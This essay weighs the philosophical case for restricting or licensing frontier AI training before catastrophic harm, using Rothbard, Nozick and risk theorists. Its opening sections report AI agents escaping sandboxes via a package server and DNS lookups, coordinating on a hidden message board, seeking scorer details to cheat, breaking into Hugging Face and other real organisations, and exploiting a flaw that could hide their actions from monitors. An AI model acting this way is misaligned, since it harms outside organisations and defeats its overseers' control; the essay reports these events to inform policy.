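# Restricting Risky Frontier AI Training Before Harm Is Proven: Justifications, Objections and Licensing Designs

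## What a training run is and how it can endanger people outside the company

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and training a new one takes weeks or months of computation on many thousands of specialised chips. Researchers, legislators and some developers disagree about whether anyone may forbid a training run, or require the company to get permission first, because of what it might do to other people. They worry most about a catastrophe, either mass deaths or AI systems that people can no longer control. No such catastrophe has happened, so anyone who wants to restrict training now has to argue from risk.

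That argument depends partly on a factual question: whether a model can harm people outside the company while it is still on its developer's own computers. If it could not, a government could leave training alone and regulate release instead. Several incidents in 2026 bear directly on this question.

### From pretraining to release

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer has the model predict each fragment of an enormous body of text from the text before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use because it only continues whatever text it receives.

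Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a fact. A grader, often a piece of software, scores each attempt, and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. Much of this training now involves agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line and take many steps without a person's input. Developers confine agents to sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with little or no access to anything outside. If the grader scores only the results, a model that happens to find a way to cheat gets better at cheating. Engineers call this long-standing problem reward hacking.

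Developers also test a model during and after training to learn what it can do. When testing for the most dangerous abilities, they often switch off some safeguards, because a model's refusals reveal little about its hacking skill. Staff begin to use the model in-house, and finally the company releases it as a service or publishes the weights. This order varies. Some models never go on sale, and a company may put a released model through more reinforcement learning. A frontier training run therefore means any computation, including later reinforcement learning, that produces or substantially improves one of the most capable general models of its time.

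The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common approximation for pretraining is six FLOP per weight for each text fragment. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion fragments would therefore take about 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would finish in about a month.

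A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers like such thresholds because a company can estimate how much computation it will use before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. But computation is only a rough proxy for danger, because better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and two models of the same size can behave quite differently depending on what the developer rewarded during training.

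### Three ways out of the building

One danger is that someone steals the model's weights. The weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the whole model and can run or retrain it without the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copy. The risk begins partway through training, once the weights are worth stealing, and grows as the model improves. None of the 2026 incidents described below was a theft of weights by an outsider, so the case for this danger depends on how valuable the weights are and how well the company protects them.

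An agent can also act on real systems while the company is still training or testing it. During this time, the sandbox protects people outside the company, but it is ordinary software with flaws that a model skilled at finding them may discover.

The third danger comes from a company's own use of an unsafe model. A developer that lets an unreleased model write its code or help build the next model gives it access that no customer would get, and a defect could pass into products that millions of people use. So far the evidence consists of weaknesses that investigators found before anything went wrong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from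 monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Company procedures also cover internal use less fully than release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for assessing the gravest risks to models deployed externally, but to internal ones only "in some cases".

Other risks arise only when a model is released. For example, a customer could use it to write malware or plan a poisoning, or someone could run a large-scale fraud through a public service. A rule about release could deal with these risks without restricting training. Anyone who wants to restrict the training run itself must point to at least one of the three dangers above or show that a finished model is too hard to secure.

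### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident began as a July 2026 test in which OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test and had set up the agents to work without internet access and apart from one another. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

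They discussed them on a message board they had made. The agents had access to an internal server for installing software packages. They found a way to leave notes on it, and then a way to reach the open internet through it. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, using login credentials that users had left exposed online and previously unknown flaws in the platform's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, that they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of these seem to have been looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but reasoned that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's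 version made no such check, and the break-in gained them nothing.

The damage was real but limited. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took production credentials and some private data. They altered one private repository, but the change never reached released software. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the intrusion had not touched the company's own platform. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face announced a breach.

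This happened in testing and arguably proves nothing about training by itself, but OpenAI also reported related behaviour in training runs. On May 8, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task whose source files were behind blocked links, and it tried and failed to force its way onto the internet. Five days later, another agent in training used a stranger's exposed access token to search Hugging Face for a missing file. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When an alert in June led responders to a test in which agents were using the improvised message board, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

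OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible, an internal research model never intended for release. As the run went on, agents more often probed the limits of their environment and sent each other unauthorised messages. Training then reinforced the probing, which OpenAI said "may have contributed" to what happened in July. That caution is warranted because the analysis was retrospective and used monitors that OpenAI had tuned with hindsight. No one outside the company checked the analysis. METR's inquiry covered a few days in July, not the earlier training incidents. METR also let OpenAI redact non-public information, though it stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

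The research model was trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, which set it apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that took a smaller part in the same attack. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale. A compute threshold could therefore bring both under a rule, but an inspector could not use it to identify which one to worry about.

The same reports also support an argument against restriction. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor that could exceed 100. OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If that is right, better containment would have prevented this harm, and forbidding the run was unnecessary.

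### September 20, and Anthropic's three incidents

An incident two months later weakened that reply. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run was working on a search task with only a stored copy of the web. It found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to question a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

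Nobody outside the company seems to have been harmed, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. It matters because it was the first such incident after OpenAI hardened its security in response to the July incident, and because it happened during training itself, even though the scoring already penalised the behaviour. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed training on October 1. No law required the pause. The pause was also a burden on OpenAI, which had already written after the July incident of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the effort to secure its research systems.

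Anthropic's disclosure shows that an agent may need little skill to break into real systems. After the Hugging Face news, the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no connection. In one incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry removed it. In the third,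 the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement had noticed anything. Anthropic considers the episode closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as their developers intend. That reading is convenient for Anthropic, but the facts mostly support it, because the models were pursuing their assigned task under false information. The first incident fits it less well, because the model noted in its written reasoning that the target was real and continued the attack. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against drawing a trend from three uncontrolled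 cases.

All three cases arose in testing. Together with OpenAI's, they leave little doubt that developing a frontier model can harm people who never agreed to take part. Training in the narrow sense has so far produced attempts and minor trespasses, while the serious intrusions came when companies tested powerful agents with their safeguards lowered. This distinction may matter less to a regulator than it seems, since a company can hardly train such a model responsibly without testing it. It does affect the remedy, because a rule on how companies contain their agents would address every incident listed here. The argument for forbidding a training run therefore has to rest on doubt that containment will keep up with the agents' abilities.

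The public list of incidents is probably incomplete. Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. The Straits Times reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some incidents will be trivial. In one outside test that OpenAI described, GPT-5.6 Sol made a server holding attack code accessible from the public internet, but the setup did not work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

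### What "no prior harm" means

By the end of 2026, frontier development had harmed organisations outside the companies. These organisations lost credentials and private data, and had to spend time and money on investigation and repair. None of these accounts reports a death, an injury or the failure of a service that lives depend on. "Without proof of prior harm" therefore means that the catastrophic harm that restriction is supposed to prevent has not occurred, although smaller harms have.

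People on either side can exploit that gap. The theft of a database doesn't prove that a later model will kill thousands. But the developers did not know where their agents were, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence that the danger is small. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material relevant to their test, and a different test could have led them to a more fragile target. How far one can reason from such near misses to a catastrophe depends on the evidence and on who bears the burden of proof.

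Legislators who responded to the incidents with bills could choose from four basic instruments. A ban forbids a kind of training run outright, or until some stated condition holds. A licence is permission that the developer must obtain before starting a run that is otherwise forbidden. The authority can refuse or withdraw it. A stop order halts a run that needed no permission to begin. Under liability, the developer may train but must pay for any damage that follows.

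## Whether putting someone at risk violates their rights

A ban, a licensing requirement or a stop order can halt a developer that has not yet caused the harm people fear. The developer has rights too. It owns or rents its chips, its engineers work there by agreement, and nobody has to buy the finished model. Many people, especially libertarians, think a government may interfere with such arrangements only to protect somebody else's rights. They ask whose rights are violated by a training run that has not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

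### The case that risk alone wrongs nobody

On this view, rights protect a person's body and property against other people. A risk that never comes true leaves both intact, so the person exposed to it has no complaint. But stopping the risky activity by force definitely interferes with someone's liberty and property. A legislature that forbids a training run is therefore certain to wrong the developer, in order to prevent a wrong that may never happen.

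Murray Rothbard, an economist and a founder of the modern libertarian movement, held close to the most extreme version of this position. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard (1982) argued that the law may forbid only a concrete, physical invasion of someone's person or justly held property. He thought "harm" was too loose a word, since a man suffers harm when a rival wins his fiancée, and so does a razor-blade seller when a competitor makes a better blade. He also argued that no one may use force before an invasion unless the other person has begun an overt act of aggression. Smith may not shoot Jones for frowning at him from across the street, however sincere Smith's terror, but he may fire first if Jones draws a gun and points it at him. Rothbard borrowed the exact test from the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who held that the person must intend a crime and the act must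 go a substantial way towards accomplishing it, so a merely risky act does not qualify.

Rothbard expected the objection that this leaves everybody exposed. He replied that the law can only redistribute risk, not reduce it overall. If I must wait for my neighbour to attack before I use force, I run a greater risk from him, but a smaller risk that a frightened neighbour will mistake me for an attacker. Rothbard wanted judges to do nothing when they can't tell whether someone is an aggressor. He held that the complainant must prove an invasion beyond reasonable doubt, and that "mere probability" is not enough.

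Rothbard was much stricter once harm had occurred. In one of his examples, Smith fires at an attacker, hits a bystander, and owes the bystander damages no matter how reasonably he behaved. Under Rothbard's rules, a developer would be free to train a model but liable for any harm it caused, even if the developer had taken reasonable care.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they invaded its property in any ordinary sense. Rothbard's principles would give Hugging Face a claim to damages and, plausibly, a right to have the agents stopped while the break-in lasted. But a new run inside a sandbox doesn't invade anyone else's property, and its developer intends no crime, so the same principles would allow it even if every engineer involved expected the agents to escape.

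That conclusion follows only if the law can shift risk but never lower it, which is hard to believe. A ban on drunk driving saves lives without creating an equal danger elsewhere. Counting road deaths can show this, despite Rothbard's reply that risk is subjective and nobody can add it up across people.

Rothbard's invasion test, too, requires deciding how much invasion is too much. He excused radio waves, which constantly cross everyone's land, because they are invisible, do no damage and don't interfere with the owner's use. *Libertarianism and Pollution*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, objects that an absolute right to control one's land allows no exemption for weak invasions, and that Rothbard's excuse would not cover most air, noise and light pollution.

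### Nozick's dilemma

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought risk was a serious problem for any theory built on rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small a chance of violating someone's right is itself a violation. Hardly anyone can accept either extreme answer. If any chance at all is a violation, nobody may drive a car or run a railway, because each carries some chance of killing a bystander. If no mere chance is a violation, a man who holds a revolver with one bullet to a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger has not wronged her if the gun doesn't fire.

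A right not to be killed could forbid a one-in-six chance of death and permit a one-in-a-billion chance if there were a cut-off between them, but nothing in the idea of such a right determines where it falls. Nozick considered a more careful version, in which an act violates a right if the probability of harm multiplied by its size, called the expected harm, reaches some fixed value (*p* × *H* ≥ *v*). A natural choice for *v* is the smallest harm that would violate a right if it were certain to happen. The natural-rights tradition, however, holds that stealing a penny violates a right. If a death counts, purely for illustration, as a loss of $10 million, then even a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected harm of one cent, so the rule again forbids nearly everything.

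Another problem with cut-offs is that risks accumulate. McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, credits the philosopher David Lewis with the case of "repeated non-offenses", in which one person commits a series of risky acts against the same victim and keeps each below the cut-off. Twenty training runs, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, would together carry about an 18% chance. Several companies could together produce the same total risk without any of them crossing the cut-off.

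Legislators choose arbitrary numbers all the time, such as speed limits, and people have good reason to respect them once chosen, so the arbitrariness isn't a practical problem. It is still a problem for the rights theorist. If a legislature chooses the number, it creates part of the right, and it can no longer claim that it merely enforces rights people already had.

McKerlie thought Nozick's argument could be answered, but that rights theories fail over risk for another reason. He thought a separate right not to be exposed to a certain degree of risk would not help, because someone would have to draw the same line for that right. His main objection is that these theories test an act against the claims of one individual at a time. He imagined a way of disposing of chemical waste that endangers several farms. If one person owned all the farms, that person's rights would forbid the disposal,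 but if the land were divided among many farmers, no single farmer's rights would. McKerlie found the disposal objectionable in both cases, and it is hard to disagree. Frontier training is similar, since a run might add very little to the danger any one person faces and still endanger eight billion people.

Nozick proposed that people who forbid a risky activity must sometimes compensate those they stop. He also suggested that looking for a threshold probability might be the wrong approach, and that a better theory would sort risky acts by some other feature. In 1974 he knew of no satisfactory theory that did so. Several philosophers have since tried to develop one. Others have challenged the objection's first premise, that a risk leaves people as they were if the harm never happens.

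### Risk as a harm in itself

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein rejects that premise. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe quotes her claim that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who inflicts one lowers the victim's welfare. She applies this even to what Judith Jarvis Thomson called pure risks, which never turn into harm. If she is right, the man with the revolver has harmed the sleeper whether or not the gun fires, and Rothbard's opponents need no new theory of rights.

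Rowe doubts that a risk of harm is itself a harm. He imagines a machine that draws one of twenty numbered balls and shoots Adam, who is sitting on a park bench, if number 13 comes up. Suppose someone looking after Adam's interests could predict with certainty that a different ball will come up. That person would pay nothing to have the machine removed. Adam still faced a risk in Finkelstein's sense, which is the long-run frequency with which such machines fire, but the risk did nothing to him. One can reply that nobody has perfect predictions, but then the risk consists in what people don't know, and Rowe sees no way for someone's beliefs to damage Adam.

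Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, raises another problem for the view that risk is itself a harm. One person faces a 50% chance of electrocution and another a 25% chance, and both are electrocuted. If the electrocution counts as 100 units of harm and the risk adds harm in proportion to its probability, the first person has suffered 150 units and the second 125. That seems wrong, because they have had the same accident. Finkelstein's solution is that the injury, if it occurs, absorbs the harm of the risk. Bowen replies that the electrocution would then make the first person only 50 units worse off than if she had escaped it, and the second 75. He also thinks people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury, so frustrating their wish to avoid risk adds nothing to their losses. His argument is persuasive, though it may not convince a reader who dislikes being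 at risk for its own sake.

Finkelstein's account would be awkward to apply to a training run. No run has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can observe how often runs do. And if risk were a harm like others, damages would often be the natural response to it. Her account would support a complaint afterwards, but it would support stopping a run only if the risk were large enough to be a grave harm by itself. By contrast, Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that if the law requires harm, imposing a risk in this frequency sense should be neither a tort (a wrong one can be sued for) nor a crime.

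This reply fails, but its failure gives opponents of restriction less support than they might hope. Rowe also describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses Adam on the pavement without his noticing. On several plausible accounts she has wronged him, although she hasn't harmed him. The objection is therefore wrong to assume that a right protects a person only from harm.

Nobody can tell whether a risk is pure or will end in harm until it is over. A flatmate who finds the man with the revolver has to decide whether to grab his arm before she knows whether the chamber is loaded. If she may grab it when the chamber is loaded, she may also do so without knowing, and she acted rightly even if the chamber turns out to have been empty. The ordinary right not to be killed is enough to justify her action. Rothbard might agree about the revolver, since pointing it is an overt act. He couldn't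 agree about a factory where one faulty valve would gas the street, because its owner means nobody any harm. A frontier developer resembles the factory owner far more than the gunman.

This is the most direct argument for stopping a run. It doesn't require a special right against risk, but it does depend on the facts. In the revolver case, the odds are known, death is seconds away, and the man loses nothing worth having by being stopped. None of these is obviously true of a training run.

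### Lost options and unchecked power

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. A walker who takes another path is unhurt, but she has lost the option of safely taking the one with the trap. Oberdiek follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in thinking that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. He thinks risk wrongs people by narrowing that range, and he calls this loss a non-material harm.

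Oberdiek's account fits traps well but has trouble with the sleeper because, as Bowen points out, it is unclear which option the gunman took from her while she slept. It also doesn't explain why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a baby, who has no autonomous choices to lose. Rowe adds that Oberdiek measures risk by what a reasonable person would believe. By that measure, someone who fires at Adam without realising that the cartridge is a blank has imposed a risk on him, even though there was no trap.

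Some of the damage of 2026 fits Oberdiek's account. While OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face, Hugging Face's users could not safely keep credentials there, whether or not an agent ever reached theirs. The risk of a worldwide catastrophe fits less well because it affects everything a person might do, so the training run closes off no particular option and leaves no safe alternative. Oberdiek can say that every option has become less safe, but at very low odds nobody changes their plans, and the loss of autonomy looks small. His account gives people a complaint about the risks they have been under and a reason to stop a run that would force them to rearrange their lives, but it is weakest when the danger is a remote catastrophe.

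In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One father, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, said he did not want to be "their real-world mistake", and his wife complained that nobody had asked them. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) treats the wife's complaint as the central one. It draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere with her at will and with impunity. On this view, the slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that a company similarly dominates people when their safety depends on decisions that it makes alone and that they cannot contest, whether or not anyone is ever hurt.

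This is the sort of theory Nozick was looking for, since it sorts risks by who controls them and doesn't require a probability threshold. It also describes frontier training rather well. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September 2026 and then resumed, both on its own judgment. Both decisions may have been wise, but people outside the company had no say in either. There are some checks on its power, because courts can make a developer pay for damage and customers can leave. Maheshwari and Nyholm allow for this by treating domination as a matter of degree.

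The theory takes too little account of the size of the danger. Someone throwing a frisbee in a crowded park also exposes strangers to a risk at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such domination may be a real but minor wrong, which the pleasures of the park outweigh. This reply is sensible, but it brings back the weighing of risks against benefits. They also accept that domination can't explain what is wrong with endangering infants or animals, and say that other principles may cover those cases.

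This account bears most clearly on the choice of policy instrument. Money doesn't end domination, because people can accept a payment and remain just as dependent on the company's decisions. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend giving those at risk a part in the decision, with institutions that check whoever imposes the risk. That supports requiring permission before a training run and halting any run that goes ahead without it, but it doesn't support a permanent ban. Once an accountable body with real power to refuse has approved the run, the complaint about domination largely disappears, even if the danger is unchanged. Whether each person at risk would have to consent is a separate problem.

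### Rights that give way, and risks people exchange

A more familiar way to escape Nozick's dilemma is to accept that people have a right against risk but let other considerations outweigh it. According to Bowen, David McCarthy defends such a right, whereas Thomson saw its appeal but concluded that we don't have it. If the right can be outweighed, no cut-off is necessary, because every risk counts to some degree. Driving infringes everybody's right slightly, but its usefulness justifies it, while the man with the revolver infringes the sleeper's right gravely for a moment's amusement.

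But then the answer depends almost entirely on the weighing. A developer who expects its model to speed up the search for new medicines can count that benefit in favor of training it, and a right that was supposed to protect individuals from such calculations becomes one more factor in them. The problem raised by McKerlie's farmers also recurs. If a regulator weighs the benefits of a run against the risk to each person separately, the benefits will almost always outweigh the risk, because each person's risk is so small. If the regulator adds the risks up, it is no longer testing the run against one individual's claims at a time.

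Someone who accepts this right has a reason to stop a run whose expected benefits don't justify its dangers, because the company infringes the right when it imposes the risk. Rowe notes that McCarthy also thinks people can owe compensation for a risk that harmed nobody, and Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his theory that liability rests on imposing risk. But negligence law offers no redress for mere exposure to risk, even when the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. Adar and Perry (2022) explain this rule in *Negligence Without Harm* and argue for changing it. Under the rule, if a run endangers millions of people but harms none of them, they have no claim in negligence for the danger alone.

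Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, and asks when others may override it. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, he holds that exposure is acceptable if and only if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving meets this condition because nearly everyone endangered by other people's cars also benefits from having cars in the world. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger doesn't meet it at any odds, since she gains nothing from it. Nozick discussed a similar idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, that people would agree to bear ordinary risks of death from one another in return for the freedom to impose them. Nozick objected that a child who dies early has borne the risks without receiving a comparable benefit.

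A training run can seem a bad bargain for the public, because a handful of companies impose a risk and nobody else can impose a comparable one on them. The companies can fairly answer that Hansson's criterion requires only that people benefit from the system that exposes them to risk, and that people who never train a model may still gain from cheaper services or better medicine. Whether the criterion is met then depends largely on how one describes the system, and the criterion doesn't settle which description is right. "Technological progress" has benefited almost everyone. It is much less clear that people benefit from a race among a few companies to build the next model first, particularly people in poor countries, who may see little of the gain.

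Even so, the criterion sets a condition that must be met before anyone may impose the risk. A government that adopted it could stop a training run until somebody showed that the people at risk stood to benefit from the arrangement. The criterion therefore supports prior restriction (a ban, licence or order that applies before any harm) more readily than a lawsuit afterwards. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the arrangement must not subject anyone to domination.

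### One risk shared by everybody

The examples in this literature mostly involve one victim, or many victims who each face a separate danger, as drivers do. The argument changes for the catastrophe that worries critics of frontier training, because it would harm a great many people at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that an activity exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the chances are independent, about 8,000 people will die. The total will almost always fall between 7,700 and 8,300, and the probability that nobody dies is effectively zero. Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before. A theory based only on each individual's chance of death therefore gives no basis for distinguishing the two activities.

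Suppose that only actual harm violates a right. An activity that kills thousands is then practically certain to violate someone's rights, while one that might kill everyone, but will probably kill nobody, probably violates no rights. This theory therefore perversely gives a stronger reason to stop the first activity than the second.

The shared risk is also harder to handle by any method that waits for harm. Independent risks cause some deaths early on, so people can measure the danger, insure against it and make someone pay. A shared risk may cause no deaths until it kills everyone exposed to it, when nobody is left to sue or to collect damages. This is a serious reason to prefer stopping an activity to suing over it. It doesn't show that a training run carries such a risk, and real cases would often fall somewhere in between, with a disaster that killed many people but left others able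 to claim. Even so, a long record without deaths reveals much less about a shared risk than about independent ones.

### When the harm passes through someone else's choice

A developer could also argue that it shouldn't be stopped because of what others may later do. A model's weights injure nobody while they sit on a server. A catastrophe usually requires someone to steal the weights or misuse the model, or the model to act in a way its developer didn't want.

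Rothbard would have been sympathetic to the view that a company shouldn't answer for other people's crimes. He rejected even the ordinary rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and he quoted the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes on the injustice of holding one man liable for another's wrong unless he actually brought it about. But suppose a company keeps ten tonnes of explosives in a shed on a residential street, behind a cheap padlock. If a thief uses them to blow up the street, the thief is the murderer, not the company. Neighbours who object beforehand, though, are objecting to the company's own decision to store explosives next to their houses behind a poor lock, not asking it to answer for the thief's crime.

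This can't be the whole answer, since thieves also kill people with stolen cars and kitchen knives, and selling those is still allowed. The explosives are different because a single theft could kill so many people, the owner could easily have foreseen and prevented it, and the neighbours can do little to protect themselves. These are differences of degree, so a later choice by someone else weakens the case against the company without removing it.

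Stolen model weights are worse than stolen dynamite in one respect, because they can be used repeatedly. But their danger is less certain, since a chemist knows what ten tonnes of explosive will do and nobody fully knows what a new model will do. In any case, the neighbours want the explosives kept in a guarded bunker a long way off, and may not object to their manufacture as such. The danger of theft likewise supports a demand for better security, and supports halting a training run only if the company can't protect the resulting weights.

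The risk that customers will misuse a model is more like the risk of selling explosives to strangers. The customer's choice comes after the sale, so a rule about sales can deal with that risk.

When the danger is the model's own behaviour, the model is like explosives that become unstable and go off in the heat, because no other person's decision stands between the company and the victims. A developer would struggle to argue that a model which plans an intrusion and selects a target has made a choice of its own. Nobody can sue a model or collect damages from it, and by OpenAI's own account, training had reinforced the probing that preceded the July break-in. A company that has rewarded a behaviour, even by accident, can hardly treat the result as a stranger's decision. Agents have also searched their sandboxes for weak points, which explosives can't do. The defence that harm depends on someone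 else's later choice is therefore weakest against the model's own behaviour, the one danger that arises during training.

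## Nozick's rule that those who are stopped must be compensated

Nozick thought people may forbid some dangerous activities, but may then owe compensation to those they stop, who might never have harmed anyone.

This is a surprising view for a philosopher who gave rights so much force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person even for a greater social good. A government that respected them couldn't stop a developer simply because the public would gain more than the developer would lose.

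Nozick imagined a society without a government, where most people pay private companies, which he called protective agencies, to defend their rights. A few "independents" pay nobody and punish wrongdoers themselves. Suppose an independent decides that one of an agency's clients has robbed him, and sets out to punish the client. The agency could let him go ahead, check his evidence later and make him pay if he was wrong, but by then the client may be dead. "Must one wait to act until afterwards?" Nozick asked. He thought the agency may hold the independent back while it investigates if the chance of a mistake is high enough, even if a mistake is not certain.

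### Why not let people act and pay afterwards

A society could instead let anyone infringe another person's rights as long as he paid full compensation, which Nozick defined as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. He assumed that the victim takes reasonable precautions, so she can't claim for losses that a prudent person would have avoided. If the payment restores her position, it is not obvious why anyone should forbid the act.

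One reason is that some wrongdoers escape. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in is worth $100,000 to the intruder and costs the victim the same amount, and that investigators catch one intruder in four. An intruder who is caught pays the victim $100,000 and another $50,000 for the investigation. A break-in then costs the intruder $37,500 on average and gains him $75,000, so it is still profitable. To deter him, the law has to add a penalty to the compensation, which in Nozick's terms means forbidding the act. The same problem arises with AI agents, since at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed.

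Nozick's second reason for banning some acts, even if victims would be compensated, is fear. Someone may think a neighbour lucky to have collected $2,000 for a broken arm. But if a stranger tells her that he may break her arm next month, and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will spend the month afraid. Her attacker could perhaps pay her for that fear too, but nobody would pay all the other people who were afraid and never attacked. A ban on assault protects them too. People don't fear every wrong in this way, and Nozick thought he wouldn't worry if he heard that someone might borrow his car and fully compensate him.

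The argument from fear gives only uncertain support for restricting a training run. Nozick noted that an act might cause no fear if the chance of harm is small enough, and he wondered whether people raised among random dangers would get used to them. If fear were the only reason for restriction, a government could stop a run that alarmed the public but would have to allow an equally dangerous one that nobody had heard of.

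Some injuries also can't be fully compensated. No payment can restore a dead person to the position she would otherwise have had, so nobody could satisfy a rule that allows killing only with full compensation. Nozick also asked how someone could know in advance that he could afford the compensation he owed. These points are much more relevant to a catastrophe than the argument from fear, because they hold even if the public is not afraid.

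Finally, paying afterwards can be unfair even when it leaves the victim no worse off. If an owner would sell something for $100 and a buyer would pay up to $300, a buyer who takes it and leaves $100 keeps all of the $200 gain. Nozick called the price they would have agreed on beforehand "market compensation". It is usually higher than full compensation (here $100), and the only accurate way to find it is to let them bargain.

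Nozick did not conclude that society should punish every infringement that those affected had not agreed to, because people would then risk punishment for accidents, and because finding everyone affected and asking them first is sometimes impossible or ruinously expensive. For acts that only might cause harm, he therefore considered payment to those injured, or to everyone put at risk, as well as prohibition.

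### What the rule requires

Nozick's main example is a driver with epilepsy. Other people may want to forbid him to drive, though he could drive all his life without hitting anyone. If they do forbid it in a society built around cars, he has to hire taxis or a chauffeur so that they can feel safer. Nozick thought they should help with the cost, but only with what the driver still needs to overcome the disadvantage after counting the money he saves by not running a car.

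The principle of compensation generalises this example. People who forbid an action that only *might* harm others must compensate anyone whom the ban disadvantages. The principle also tests whether a ban is worthwhile. If those who want the ban value the added security less than the compensation they would owe, they will be unwilling or unable to pay, and Nozick thought they should then not impose it.

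Nozick held that people may have a right to forbid an action only on condition that they compensate the person they stop. This was his reply to the objection that they either have a right to forbid the action, and so owe nothing, or have no such right and should leave the driver alone. The reply is coherent, but it doesn't show that anyone has such a conditional right. Nozick relied mainly on examples to support that claim, and admitted that he had not derived the principle from anything deeper.

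Nozick did not want to compensate everyone whose plans a ban upsets. He thought that someone who stops a man from playing Russian roulette on her owes him nothing. His other exception is closer to AI training. A manufacturer wants to use a very efficient process that may endanger the people living near his factory. Nozick wrote that if they stop him, they should "surely not" have to make up the profit he loses.

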